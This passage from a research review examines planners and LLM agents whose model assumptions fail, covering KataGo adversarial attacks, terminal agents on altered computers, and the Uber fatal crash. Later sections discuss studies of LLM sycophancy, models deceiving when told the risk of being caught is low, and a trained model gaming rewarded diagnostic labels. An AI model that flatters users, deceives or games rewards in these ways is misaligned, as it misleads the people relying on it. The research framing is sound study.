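Researchers used to judge world models mainly by how accurately they predicted the next observation. Work from 2026 measures more directly whether a model leads a planner to good actions. Wang and colleagues compared 55 models in the grid world with the key and the door. The rank correlation between a model's total prediction error and the planner's success was −0.25, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with higher success. The correlation was −0.84 when they counted only error on the details that mattered to the task. They knew which details mattered because they had built the world and could solve it exactly. The method did not work well when they estimated which details mattered from a learned model instead.

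In *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models rank actions correctly. They took a recorded step (a starting situation, an action and the result) and looked for a slightly different action that the model ranked above the recorded one for reaching that result. Then they ran both actions in the simulator. In all four environments, they found cases where the action the model ranked higher ended up further from the recorded result than the recorded action did.

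These are small examples of the inversions that the exploitability theorem predicts, and one small step away from a recorded action was enough to find one. The researchers then added a penalty during training for preferring the alternatives. The success rate rose from 66.0% to 71.4% for one model in a task where a jointed arm has to reach a target, and from 82.0% to 95.8% in a strict version of a task of moving between two rooms. Each figure comes from one trained model, tested with five sets of random numbers for the planner, so luck in training may account for some of the difference.

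In the same experiments, planners that used models trained only to minimise prediction error did little better than random, and in the arm task they did worse, succeeding 11% of the time against 14% for random actions. This is probably because such a network can give every picture the same code. The next code is then perfectly predictable but contains no information about the world.

### Planners that are all equally optimistic

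If planners do badly because they exploit their models, a planner that optimises more effectively should be more over-optimistic. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, measured this in two simulated tasks where a small robot has to reach a series of goals without entering a hazard. The first violation ends the episode. The world models learned only from recorded attempts.

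Younger compared two kinds of planner. Sampling planners draw thousands of random action sequences, keep the ones that score best in the model and draw new ones near them. The gradient-based planner starts with one plan and improves it step by step, using the slopes of the model's predictions to decide what to change. It can start from its previous plan or from one that a small sampling planner found.

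Every planner expected more reward than it got, by nearly the same amount:

| Steps planned ahead | Average over-prediction, lowest to highest planner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.05 to 2.19 |
| 20 | 2.20 to 2.44 |
| 30 | 2.41 to 2.56 |

Younger found no evidence that the gradient-based planner with a sampled start exploited the model more than sampling did. Most of the optimism probably came from the model's estimate of what happens after the planned steps. That estimate is high for every plan because it reflects the better actions in the records rather than the average ones. If it is raised by the same amount for every plan, their ranking doesn't change.

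In the main comparison, the gradient-based planner ended 58% of episodes in a violation when it started from its own previous plan, against 21% with a sampled start and 25% for each sampling planner. Yet the version that started from its previous plan was the least optimistic of all the planners at ten steps. It probably failed because it got stuck near a bad plan, a weakness of the search rather than the model.

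The models were also fairly good at identifying danger. In tests with a safety margin, between 93% and 98% of each planner's violations came soon after a plan that the model had rated unsafe. Sometimes there may have been no safe plan left to find. Planners that looked further ahead also had fewer violations, although the proofs allow a model's errors to do more harm over a longer horizon. Younger trained a separate model for each horizon, so the improvement may have come from the models rather than the longer horizon.

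Younger's measurement of optimism uses only steps at least 299 steps before the end of an episode, because it depends on how much reward followed each plan. About two thirds of the violations happened within the first 300 steps, so most failed episodes contributed almost nothing to the averages. The planners may have differed in optimism just before a crash, even if they were equally optimistic while things went well.

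Giving the same planner more search tests reversal more directly. Younger ran two sampling planners, each with 512 and then 65,536 sequences per round. In the first task, the extra search raised one planner's average reward from 0.87 to 1.15 and left its violation rate almost unchanged. The other planner's average reward fell from 0.98 to 0.94, and its violations rose from 18% to 26% of episodes. That looks like a mild reversal, but with 120 episodes per setting it could be chance. In the second task, both planners earned more reward with the extra search and were about as safe as before.

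### How a superhuman Go program loses to a weak player

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

KataGo chooses a move by combining a search with a neural network. The search tries out moves and replies, following the rules exactly. It usually can't reach the end of the game, so where each sequence of moves stops, it uses the network's estimate of who will win. KataGo's strength depends partly on its number of visits, which is roughly how many positions it examines for each move. The network learned from games that KataGo played against itself, so it had little training on positions that such games rarely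 reach.

The attackers trained against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could feed positions to its network and see the outputs but had no direct access to its weights. The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

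A second attacker found a more serious weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture, when it was too late to save the stones.

Amateurs could beat this attacker at Go, but its method was simple enough for a human to copy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a professional almost certain to win.

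The rules in KataGo's search were correct, but the search also depends on the premise that the network's estimates are reliable in every position it reaches. This is usually true in the kind of game KataGo plays against itself, but it is false for some large rings of stones. More search can't correct the premise during a game, because it only evaluates more positions with the same fixed network. Training can change the network, though, so its misjudgement of rings may be partly an estimation error caused by too few examples.

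### What more search did

More search still helped KataGo. Against the second attacker, which amateurs can beat, KataGo lost every game without search and 97% of games with 4,096 visits per move. It lost 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million. Deeper search sometimes detects the capture early enough to prevent it, but ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

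The stronger optimiser did better with the same network, which is the opposite of a reversal. The attacker's results may show a reversal. The attacker also searched, but its model assumed that KataGo played straight from its network without searching, which was false in most of these games. The attacker did best with 128 to 600 visits, and more search didn't help and may have hurt its results.

An attack that worked against the latest KataGo network failed against a much earlier, weaker one. This suggests that KataGo acquired the weakness as it became stronger. The result isn't a reversal in the sense used here, because the two networks are different models.

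### How later defences fared

In December 2022, KataGo's developers added games that start from positions with rings of stones to its training. These games were 0.08% of the total at first. By May 2023, KataGo could beat the original attacker almost every time. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later networks and tried two more. They trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds, and they built a new Go program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network processes the board in small patches, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might make KataGo bad at judging large groups. The table lists the results of attackers trained against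 each defended program. The figures for December 2023 also appear in *Beyond the Board*, an article on the website of the research institute FAR.AI.

| Program | Defence | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 97% at 4,096 visits, 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Some training on rings | 47% at 4,096 visits, 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More training on rings | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
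| KataGo, May 2024 | Training on newer attacks as well | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Repeated training against new attackers | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| New program | Vision transformer | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The table shows that a new attacker could still find a weakness in every defended program. It doesn't rank the defences, because the attackers had different amounts of training. All the attackers used some version of the ring. Human players find these versions about equally easy to handle, but a network that had learned to defend against one could still lose to another.

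The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker, which won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits. Defending against a fixed attack also takes little computation. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training a Go program against a large enough collection of attacks may protect it.

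The transformer also lost, so convolutional networks are unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play training a more likely cause. A program that only plays copies of itself may never see a position that reveals its mistakes, because both players misjudge that position in the same way.

They also found an attack that did not involve rings. Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier position. The attacker set up a situation in which KataGo gave away two stones and then couldn't recapture because of this rule. The attacker won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, eight times the number it needs to play at a superhuman level. KataGo had trained with the rule, and its network received a list of the moves that the rule forbade. But the rule hardly ever changes which move is best, so the network could do well in ordinary games while ignoring it. More search defended against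 this attack better than against the ring, because the trap was only a few moves deep.

### Small changes to Breakout

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky and colleagues (2017) used A3C, a standard trial-and-error method, to train an agent on the original game, then tested it on altered versions without further training. In one version, the paddle was slightly higher, a change a human player would barely notice. Another had an unbreakable wall in the middle of the screen. The agent did far worse on the new layouts.

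The A3C agent had no explicit world model, so its assumptions are hard to identify exactly. Its behaviour suggests that it had learned which movements worked on particular pictures rather than how balls bounce off paddles. Training on a single layout does not reward an agent for distinguishing the two.

Kansky and colleagues' own system did much better on the altered games. It learned rules about how nearby objects affect one another and used them to plan, and these rules were still true after the paddle was moved. The system also had an advantage because its input was a description of the objects on the screen. Its designers had in effect given it a true premise, that the game consists of objects that interact when they are close together.

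### Shortfall, degradation or reversal

Of the experiments described here, only the point robot and KataGo experiments varied the optimiser's strength while keeping the model fixed, and neither showed a clear reversal in the main agent. The clearest case is still the Lunar Lander experiment by Arumugam and colleagues.

| Experiment | Shortfall | Degradation | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned shooting game | Yes, very large at low temperatures | Not tested | Not tested, because the temperature changed the model |
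| Action rankings in learned models | Not the main measure | Not tested | Not tested, but the models ranked some actions wrongly |
| Point-robot planners | Yes, about equal for all planners | Not tested | No clear sign |
| KataGo against trained attackers | Yes, it lost games it was over 99% sure of winning | Yes, when it met a new kind of opponent | No, more search helped it |
| Altered Breakout | Not measured | Yes | Not tested |
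| Lunar Lander | Yes | Not tested | Yes |

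## Experiments with language-model agents whose assumptions stop holding

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose its actions one at a time. A terminal agent, for example, types a command into a computer, reads the output and decides what to type next. Its assumptions about how computers usually behave come from the language model's training rather than from an explicit world model. For instance, it assumes that a folder accepts new files or that a log file contains ordinary text.

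These assumptions are weaker than premises in the strict sense, because the agent could revise them. KataGo's network can't change during a game, but a language model that reads "permission denied" can change its plan without retraining. These experiments therefore test whether agents drop an assumption when evidence against it is available.

### Breaking one assumption at a time

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline called AGNI that finds an assumption behind an agent's successful run and changes the computer so that the assumption no longer holds. The agent's instruction and the tests that grade its work stay the same, and nobody tells the agent about the change.

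In one task, the agent has to start a server in the background and then use it to register a small statistical model. Successful runs started the server with a standard command called nohup. AGNI added a fake nohup that the computer finds before the real one and that does not start the server. The real command is still on the computer, and starting the server without nohup also works.

The pipeline has five steps, and GPT-5.5 does the work in each of them:

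1. It attempts the original task eight times. AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails.
2. It reads the attempts and lists the assumptions behind them, such as which files exist, which commands work, what the agent may do and how programs respond.
3. It proposes changes that would break one of these assumptions. AGNI discards duplicates and changes that look impractical or unlikely to matter.
4. It builds the changed environment and writes a new solution. The new solution must pass the tests, and the original solution must fail them.
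5. It attempts the changed task eight times. At least one attempt must pass, every passing attempt must have adapted to the change, and none of the eight may have cheated.

A random change might not affect the agent's strategy, or might make the task impossible. Steps 4 and 5 rule out both cases, so an agent that fails has missed an available workaround.

Because of these same steps, the size of the fall in success is not an estimate of how often ordinary software updates would break an agent. AGNI keeps only changes that defeat a known solution, so some fall is built in, and the researchers chose the final tasks to cover a range of difficulty. The changes are fairly realistic, though. GPT-5.5, acting as a judge, rated 72% of them 4 or 5 out of 5 for plausibility, where 4 means a recognisable real change.

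### How far success fell

Seven models attempted each task five times in its original form and five times in its changed form. The tasks came from the collections Endless Terminals, TB-Lite and Terminal-Bench 2. The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed.

| Model | Endless Terminals: original | Changed | TB-Lite: original | Changed | Terminal-Bench 2: original | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
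| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 93.2 | 71.7 | 88.8 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 65.0 | 39.5 | 75.9 | 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 83.6 | 58.3 | 73.8 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 70.2 | 49.3 | 66.0 | 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 52.7 | 17.6 | 28.0 | 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 48.3 | 16.6 | 40.0 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 32.4 | 10.3 | 21.1 | 6.9 |

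Every model did worse on every collection, by 9 to 49 percentage points. How well a model did on the original tasks did not reliably predict how much its performance dropped. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini started ahead of Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash but ended about 12 points behind both.

But the stronger models still mostly did better. On TB-Lite, the seven models finished in the same order with and without the changes. On Terminal-Bench 2, only GPT-5.4-mini was out of order, dropping from second place to fourth.

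Falls in percentage points also understate the effect on weak models, because a model that rarely succeeds can't fall by many points. Mistral-Large-3 lost only 14 points on Terminal-Bench 2, but that was two thirds of its successes, while GPT-5.5 lost a tenth of its successes. On all three collections, the three weakest models lost between half and just over two thirds of their successes, and every other model lost less than 40%.

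The comparison between models is rough. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini ran with high reasoning effort, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Grok-4.20 ran without reasoning. Using GPT-5.5 to help build the tasks could also bias its score in either direction. AGNI dropped every task that GPT-5.5 could never solve, which raises its score, but the changes target assumptions that GPT-5.5 had made, which lowers it. The other models seem to have made much the same assumptions, because they used the changed part of the computer in at least 90% of their runs on changed tasks.

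None of this is a reversal, because GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi-2.6, like the earlier and later KataGo networks, are different models.

### Where runs go wrong

Some changes produce an error message, but others produce only a strange result. In one task, the agent has to count the lines in some log files that contain words such as ERROR. AGNI saved the files in a different text encoding, which puts a zero byte after each letter, so the usual search reports a count of zero. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini inspected the raw bytes, identified the encoding and got the right counts. In another, GPT-5.5 also treated the zero counts as suspicious, but it repeated similar searches and concluded that the words weren't there.

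Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label every step of the runs on changed Endless Terminals tasks. The figures for GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 show where the two models part ways:

| Share of runs in which the agent | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| treated the evidence as unexpected | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| identified the cause | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| changed its method and got past the obstacle | 77.5% | 47.1% |
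| repeated a failed approach at least once | 9.8% | 40.7% |

The two models noticed equally often that something was wrong, but Grok-4.20 was much less likely to identify the problem and much more likely to try the same thing again. Other models stopped early. Mistral-Large-3 declared the task finished straight after a failed or partial step in 31% of runs, compared with 14% for GPT-5.5.

A new method also worked more often when the agent had first identified the cause of the obstacle. After getting past the obstacle, GPT-OSS-120B went on to pass 64% of the time if it had diagnosed the cause and 22% of the time if it had not. Diagnosis may not explain the whole difference, because a change that is easy to diagnose may also be easy to work around.

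Telling the agent about the change in advance, without saying how to handle it, recovered 72% of the lost success on average, with a range of 59% to 82% across models. Most of the loss therefore came from having to discover the change during the run. The rest came from tasks that agents failed even when they knew about the change.

More reasoning usually helped too. On the changed tasks, GPT-5.4-mini passed 41.5% of its attempts at low effort and 61.9% at high effort, while GPT-OSS-120B rose from 22.2% to 35.3%. This is the study's closest test for a reversal, since the network stays the same and only the amount of reasoning varies. The only hint of a reversal is Kimi-2.6, which passed 74.7% at medium effort and 70.8% at high effort, but with 140 tasks that difference could be due to chance.

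A language model can use extra reasoning to refine a plan that rests on a bad assumption, or to question the assumption itself. The extra search in KataGo and the extra hidden units in Lunar Lander could only help those optimisers search more thoroughly inside a fixed model.

### Training agents on changed computers

Can training make agents better at this? Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in several ways. The basic method, GRPO, has the model attempt each task many times and strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that passed. A variant called ECHO also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print, which amounts to training its world model directly. These are the results on Endless Terminals tasks that the model had not seen in training:

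| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Changed as a share of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 20% |
| GRPO on ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 20% |
| ECHO on ordinary tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% | 38% |
| GRPO, half ordinary tasks and half changed versions of other tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 49% |
| GRPO, each task in both versions | 59.8% | 29.5% | 49% |
| The same, with a label for each action | 64.3% | 37.9% | 59% |

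Ordinary GRPO improved the model's success on the original tasks, but changing the tasks still reduced that success by as large a proportion as before. Replacing half of the training tasks with changed ones more than doubled its success on changed tasks and barely reduced its success on the original ones. In the last row, the model also had to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying, which improved its results further.

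On changed tasks, the model trained with ECHO kept nearly twice as large a share of its original success rate as the model trained with GRPO. The drops in percentage points, 42 with ECHO and 46 with GRPO, make this advantage look smaller. One comparison with a small model isn't enough to establish why ECHO did better. One plausible explanation is that a model that predicts the terminal's output can more easily tell when that output is odd.

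Rewarding the labels themselves was less useful. One reward function gave points for trying new fixes after a failure, but only if the model had labelled an action "diagnose" or "revise". The share of failures followed within two actions by one of these labels rose from 32% to 88%. But the share of commands that failed rose from 17% to 41%, and success on changed tasks fell to 25.1%. The model had probably learned to produce the pattern that earned the reward rather than to find the causes of failures.

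AGNI produced both the training and the test changes, so the gains may partly reflect familiarity with its style. On TB-Lite, whose tasks come from elsewhere, training on both versions raised success on changed tasks only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

### A hidden rule that changes without notice

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose decisions start to earn less, a failure that is harder for an agent to detect than being unable to start a server.

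In each episode, the agent handles a series of cases, for instance in finance or healthcare. Each case lists several numbers, and the agent chooses one of four actions, from the mildest to the strongest. A hidden rule determines the best action. The agent knows the four general forms the rule might take, but not which form applies, which numbers matter or in which direction they affect the best action. Before each batch of cases, it can make up test cases and see what every action would earn.

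Partway through, the rule changes without announcement. One number stops mattering, another takes its place, and the effect of a third reverses. The new rule has the same general form as the old one, so an agent could describe it. The failed assumption is that what the agent learned earlier is still true.

Wang and colleagues scored eight models on a scale where random choices average 0 and perfect choices earn 100. Gemini-3.8-Flash scored highest, at 67. GPT-6 Sol scored 62, and GPT-6 Luna, from the same developer, scored 35. Six of the models had learned enough before the change for their scores to fall after it, and they dropped by an average of 27 points in the first batch after the change. By the last two batches, these models had partly recovered but were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level.

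The researchers also asked the agents to describe the rule, once just before the change and once at the end. The two descriptions were identical in 36.3% of eligible episodes, and in 65.6% of those with GPT-6 Luna. Agents were more likely to notice that a different number mattered than that a familiar one had changed direction. They got the replacement right but missed the change of direction in 17.7% of episodes, while the reverse happened in only 4.1%.

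Requiring agents to run a minimum number of test cases raised the average from 34 per episode to 54, but the average score fell by 2 points. Leaving the agent's completed cases and choices in view raised scores by 9.4 points on average. In the standard version these disappear and only the earnings remain, so the agent can see that it is earning less but can't look back at the decisions responsible. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from the design of the experiment, and an agent with a full record of its work might do better.

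One model, Qwen3.8-27B, did worse with the full record because it nearly stopped running its own tests and kept relying on old cases after the rule had changed.

### A puzzle where everything changes at once

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, tested five models on a grid puzzle in which the agent has to collect three pieces of a key and leave by a door. The agent sees only the squares around it, and sometimes sees them wrongly. Hazards spread, the conditions for moving change every 25 steps, the agent jumps to another square every 50 steps, and its abilities change every 100 steps.

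The best model solved 50% of the puzzles on the smallest grid, 42% on the middle one and 38% on the largest. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka stress that the models ranked differently depending on the size of the grid. With 50 puzzles per size, however, a success rate near 40% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so chance could explain most of the differences among the top four models.

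The study is also weak evidence about broken assumptions. The main comparison doesn't include the same puzzles without changes, so it can't show how much of the failure the changes caused. GPT-5 mini's successful runs on the smallest grid took 23 steps on average, so many of them must have ended before the conditions first changed at step 25. The instructions also warned the agents that the world might change, which AGNI does not do. Separate tests of single disturbances used five puzzles per setting, too few to support firm conclusions about any one disturbance.

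### Asking a simulator for confirmation

An agent might avoid some of these failures if it could try an action in a simulator before committing to it. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave this option to nine models that can read images. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in and moving objects with a robot arm. The simulator was an exact copy of the task, so its predictions were always right.

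On average, access to a perfect world model made six of the nine language models perform worse and two slightly better, and made no difference to one. Llama-4 Maverick consulted the world model in over 99% of cases, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 consulted it in about a fifth of cases, and its success rate rose by only one point overall, though it rose from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake task. Agents that often ran simulations tended to plan again and again without acting. In the procedure that Qian and colleagues describe, each simulated step also uses up one of the agent's limited steps, which may explain part of the harm.

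Qian and colleagues also gave the models questions about pictures, with a video generator as the simulator. The models mostly used the generator to check an answer they had already chosen. This can catch a mistake, but the generator may also produce a convincing picture of a wrong answer and make the agent more confident in it. They suggest that agents should simulate several possible answers and compare each one with the evidence, but they did not test this.

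In the tasks with the exact simulator, poor results must come from using the simulator badly, as with the lost position in the Manhattan network. A better world model is therefore not enough to correct an agent that uses it only to test its first idea.

### A theory of flattery

The agents in these experiments could have revised their assumptions but often didn't. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that some bad habits of language models persist because the models learn with a premise that no feedback can correct. Their theory builds on Berk-Nash equilibrium, in which an agent acts optimally according to whichever of its wrong models fits best.

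Their main example is flattery, or sycophancy. A user says something false, and the agent can agree or correct the user. The user approves of agreement with probability a and of correction with probability c. The agent wants approval and has to learn these two probabilities, but its model contains only one number, θ:

chance of approval for agreeing = θ

chance of approval for correcting = 1 − θ

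The agent can believe that users like agreement or that they like accuracy, but not that they like both or neither. If it agrees a share s of the time, the value of θ that fits its experience best is

θ = s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − c)

It then prefers to agree if θ is above one half and to correct if θ is below one half.

Suppose users approve of agreement 60% of the time and of correction 80% of the time, so that correcting is the better choice. What the agent learns depends on what it has been doing:

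| Habit | Best-fitting θ | Approval it expects for agreeing | Approval it expects for correcting | Approval it gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Always corrects | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Both habits sustain themselves. The agent that always agrees expects 60% approval and gets 60%, so, like the worker who misjudged the tax rate, it sees no shortfall that would alert it to a mistake. With these numbers, an agent ends up flattering if more than three quarters of its experience comes from agreeing.

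If users usually disapprove of both answers, the agent keeps switching between them. Suppose users approve of agreement 20% of the time and of correction 40%. An agent that agrees with them gets mostly disapproval, concludes that they want accuracy, and starts correcting them. It still gets more disapproval than approval, so it concludes that they want agreement and switches back, much like the monopolist whose price never settled. If the agent remembers all its feedback, it agrees a quarter of the time in the long run.

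An agent with a separate number for each answer would learn to be accurate whenever users approved of correction more often than of agreement. For the agent with one number, accuracy is the only possible outcome if users approve of correction more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time. Xu and colleagues apply the same equations to hallucination, where the two answers are a fluent falsehood and a plain truth.

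The premise is that the two probabilities add up to one, and the result depends on whether this is true. It is true when users see both answers side by side and pick the better one, because exactly one answer wins each time. The theory therefore fits a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer better than it fits pairwise comparisons, which are a common source of training data for language models.

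### What the flattery experiment can tell apart

Xu and colleagues tested the theory on six models, one each from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT-4o and GPT-5 families. In each round, the user made a false claim, such as that the Earth is flat, and the model chose either to agree or to correct the user. The researchers asked the model to maximise a user satisfaction score and gave approval at random, with probabilities they varied between runs. Each run had 50 rounds, and the model could see the ten most recent.

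The results broadly matched the four cases in the theory. Models reliably corrected the user when only correction usually earned approval, and nearly always agreed when only agreement did. When both usually earned approval, the results varied widely from run to run. The models switched between correcting and agreeing most often when neither usually earned approval.

This rules out an agent that already knows both probabilities and picks the better answer. It doesn't show that the models had the false premise, because an agent without it could behave in much the same way if it had a short memory and experimented too little. Such an agent might keep a separate estimate for each answer, forget anything more than ten rounds old, assume a 50% chance of approval for an answer it hasn't tried lately, and always give the answer with the higher estimate. If both answers usually earn approval, it tends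 to stay with the first one that works. If neither does, failures lower its estimate for the answer it is giving until the other estimate is higher, so it keeps switching.

The researchers also relied on whatever the models had learned in training, and did nothing to give them a belief with only one number. They did not measure what approval a model expected for the answer it didn't choose. That measurement would distinguish the two explanations, because after a long run of approval for agreeing, an agent with the false premise should expect disapproval for correcting, while an agent with two estimates should be unsure.

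### Do beliefs matter more than penalties?

The second part of the theory concerns deception. An honest action earns 10. A deceptive one earns 100 if it succeeds and loses 100 if someone catches it. At a probability q of being caught, deception is worth

100(1 − q) − 100q = 100 − 200q

This equals 10 when q is 0.45, so deception is the better choice only below that risk. Suppose the agent's model can't represent a risk above 10%. Even if the real risk is 100%, the agent's best-fitting belief is 10%, at which deception still seems to be worth 80, so it keeps deceiving. An agent that can't represent a risk below 90% never deceives, even if the real risk is zero.

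Xu and colleagues conclude that whether an agent deceives depends on the range of its beliefs, not on the size of penalties or the real risk of being caught. Their theory supports this for the real risk but not for penalties, because the penalty helps determine the point at which deception stops being worthwhile. If the penalty were more than 800 instead of 100, an agent that believed in a 10% risk would expect deception to be worth less than 10 and would choose honesty. The experiments varied the chance of being caught but not the penalty, so they don't support the claim about penalties either.

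Six models played this game for 50 rounds, again with the last ten in view. The system prompt, which contains the instructions given before a conversation, told them that the risk of being caught was very low, very high or somewhere in between. Models told that the risk was very low deceived nearly every time, even when they were nearly certain to be caught. Models told that it was very high almost never deceived, even when there was no risk at all. The rest deceived less as the actual risk rose, but often continued past the point where deception stopped benefiting them.

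The first result is the most informative. An agent that believes it has a 10% chance of being caught expects to earn 80 a round. If it is caught every time, it loses 100 a round, which is 180 less than it expected. The models could see ten such losses and still continued. This is good evidence that a prompt can outweigh contrary experience, but weaker evidence that the models held a belief they could not revise. Developers train language models to follow the system prompt, and a model may play the part the prompt describes without believing it.

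Xu and colleagues recommend building agents that are unable to believe deception is safe. In their theory, this works only if the agent's lowest possible estimate of the risk stays above the break-even point, which rises with the reward for successful deception. If that reward were 10,000 instead of 100, deception would be worthwhile at any risk below about 99%, and an agent whose lowest possible estimate was 90% would no longer be safe. Whoever sets this minimum estimate has to know the largest reward the agent will ever encounter.

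### Fifty rounds and the long run

Like Berk's theorem, the theory describes where a learner ends up as its data grow without limit. In the experiments, the data stopped growing after ten rounds, because each new round then replaced an old one. The models' weights also stayed fixed, whereas Xu and colleagues attribute flattery to training, which changes the weights.

The stated justification for the shortcut is research suggesting that a language model reading a series of examples behaves somewhat like a Bayesian learner. Even if that is right, the experiment tests only how models respond to a short record of stated payoffs. A model might handle such a record badly and still learn well over millions of training examples, or handle it well and still have learned to flatter in training.

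A closer test would train two copies of one model, one that starts out flattering users and one that starts out correcting them. Both behaviours would receive approval more than half the time, but correction would receive it more often. If the theory is right, the flattering copy should keep flattering even after it has tried correction often enough for an unbiased learner to see the difference. If it switches to correction at that point, its earlier flattery was due to a lack of data rather than a false premise.

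## The record of deployed systems

Investigators of a crash or a financial loss have a single run to study, in which several things usually went wrong together. Unlike experimenters, they cannot rerun it and change one thing at a time, so they can seldom find out how a weaker planner with the same model would have done. They also study failures far more often than successes. But these cases involve real losses, and the records often show what people knew beforehand.

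### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the seconds before the crash from the car's own data.

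The software planned a smooth path along a mapped route and changed it to avoid anything it expected to be in the way. To predict where an object would go, it combined the usual goal of that type of object with the object's past positions. Two premises of this method were false:

- Pedestrians have no goal of crossing the road unless they are near a crosswalk.
- An object whose classification changes is a new object, with no past positions.

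The software could still use a person's speed and direction to predict that they would cross elsewhere, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
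| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the evidence that she was moving across the road. When it kept a classification long enough to take her movement into account, it assumed that she was travelling along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do.

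A correct prediction 3.9 seconds before impact would have given the car enough time to stop. The car was then 74 metres from the point of impact and could have stopped in about 42 metres, even though the software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and built up to that limit gradually. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its limits. It then held off braking for one second. Its designers had built in this delay because they worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. After that second, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car only gradually, because it wasn't designed to brake hard just to soften an impact.

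The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, rather than either premise. While the car was moving, she had spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, and she looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB also blamed Uber's weak safety culture, including poor supervision of operators, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly because of drugs. Uber had relied on the operator as its main protection against software errors, so the company's plan also depended on a false premise, that she would be watching the road.

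The software's premises had been false all along. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. The operators' training included motorised dummies that stepped into the road. The company's crash records gave less warning, because in 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents they listed in autonomous mode, another vehicle had hit the test car.

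After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it could predict a pedestrian crossing anywhere, kept an object's past positions when its classification changed, and no longer had the one-second wait. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation tested several improvements together, including better recognition, so it can't show how much each false premise contributed to the crash.

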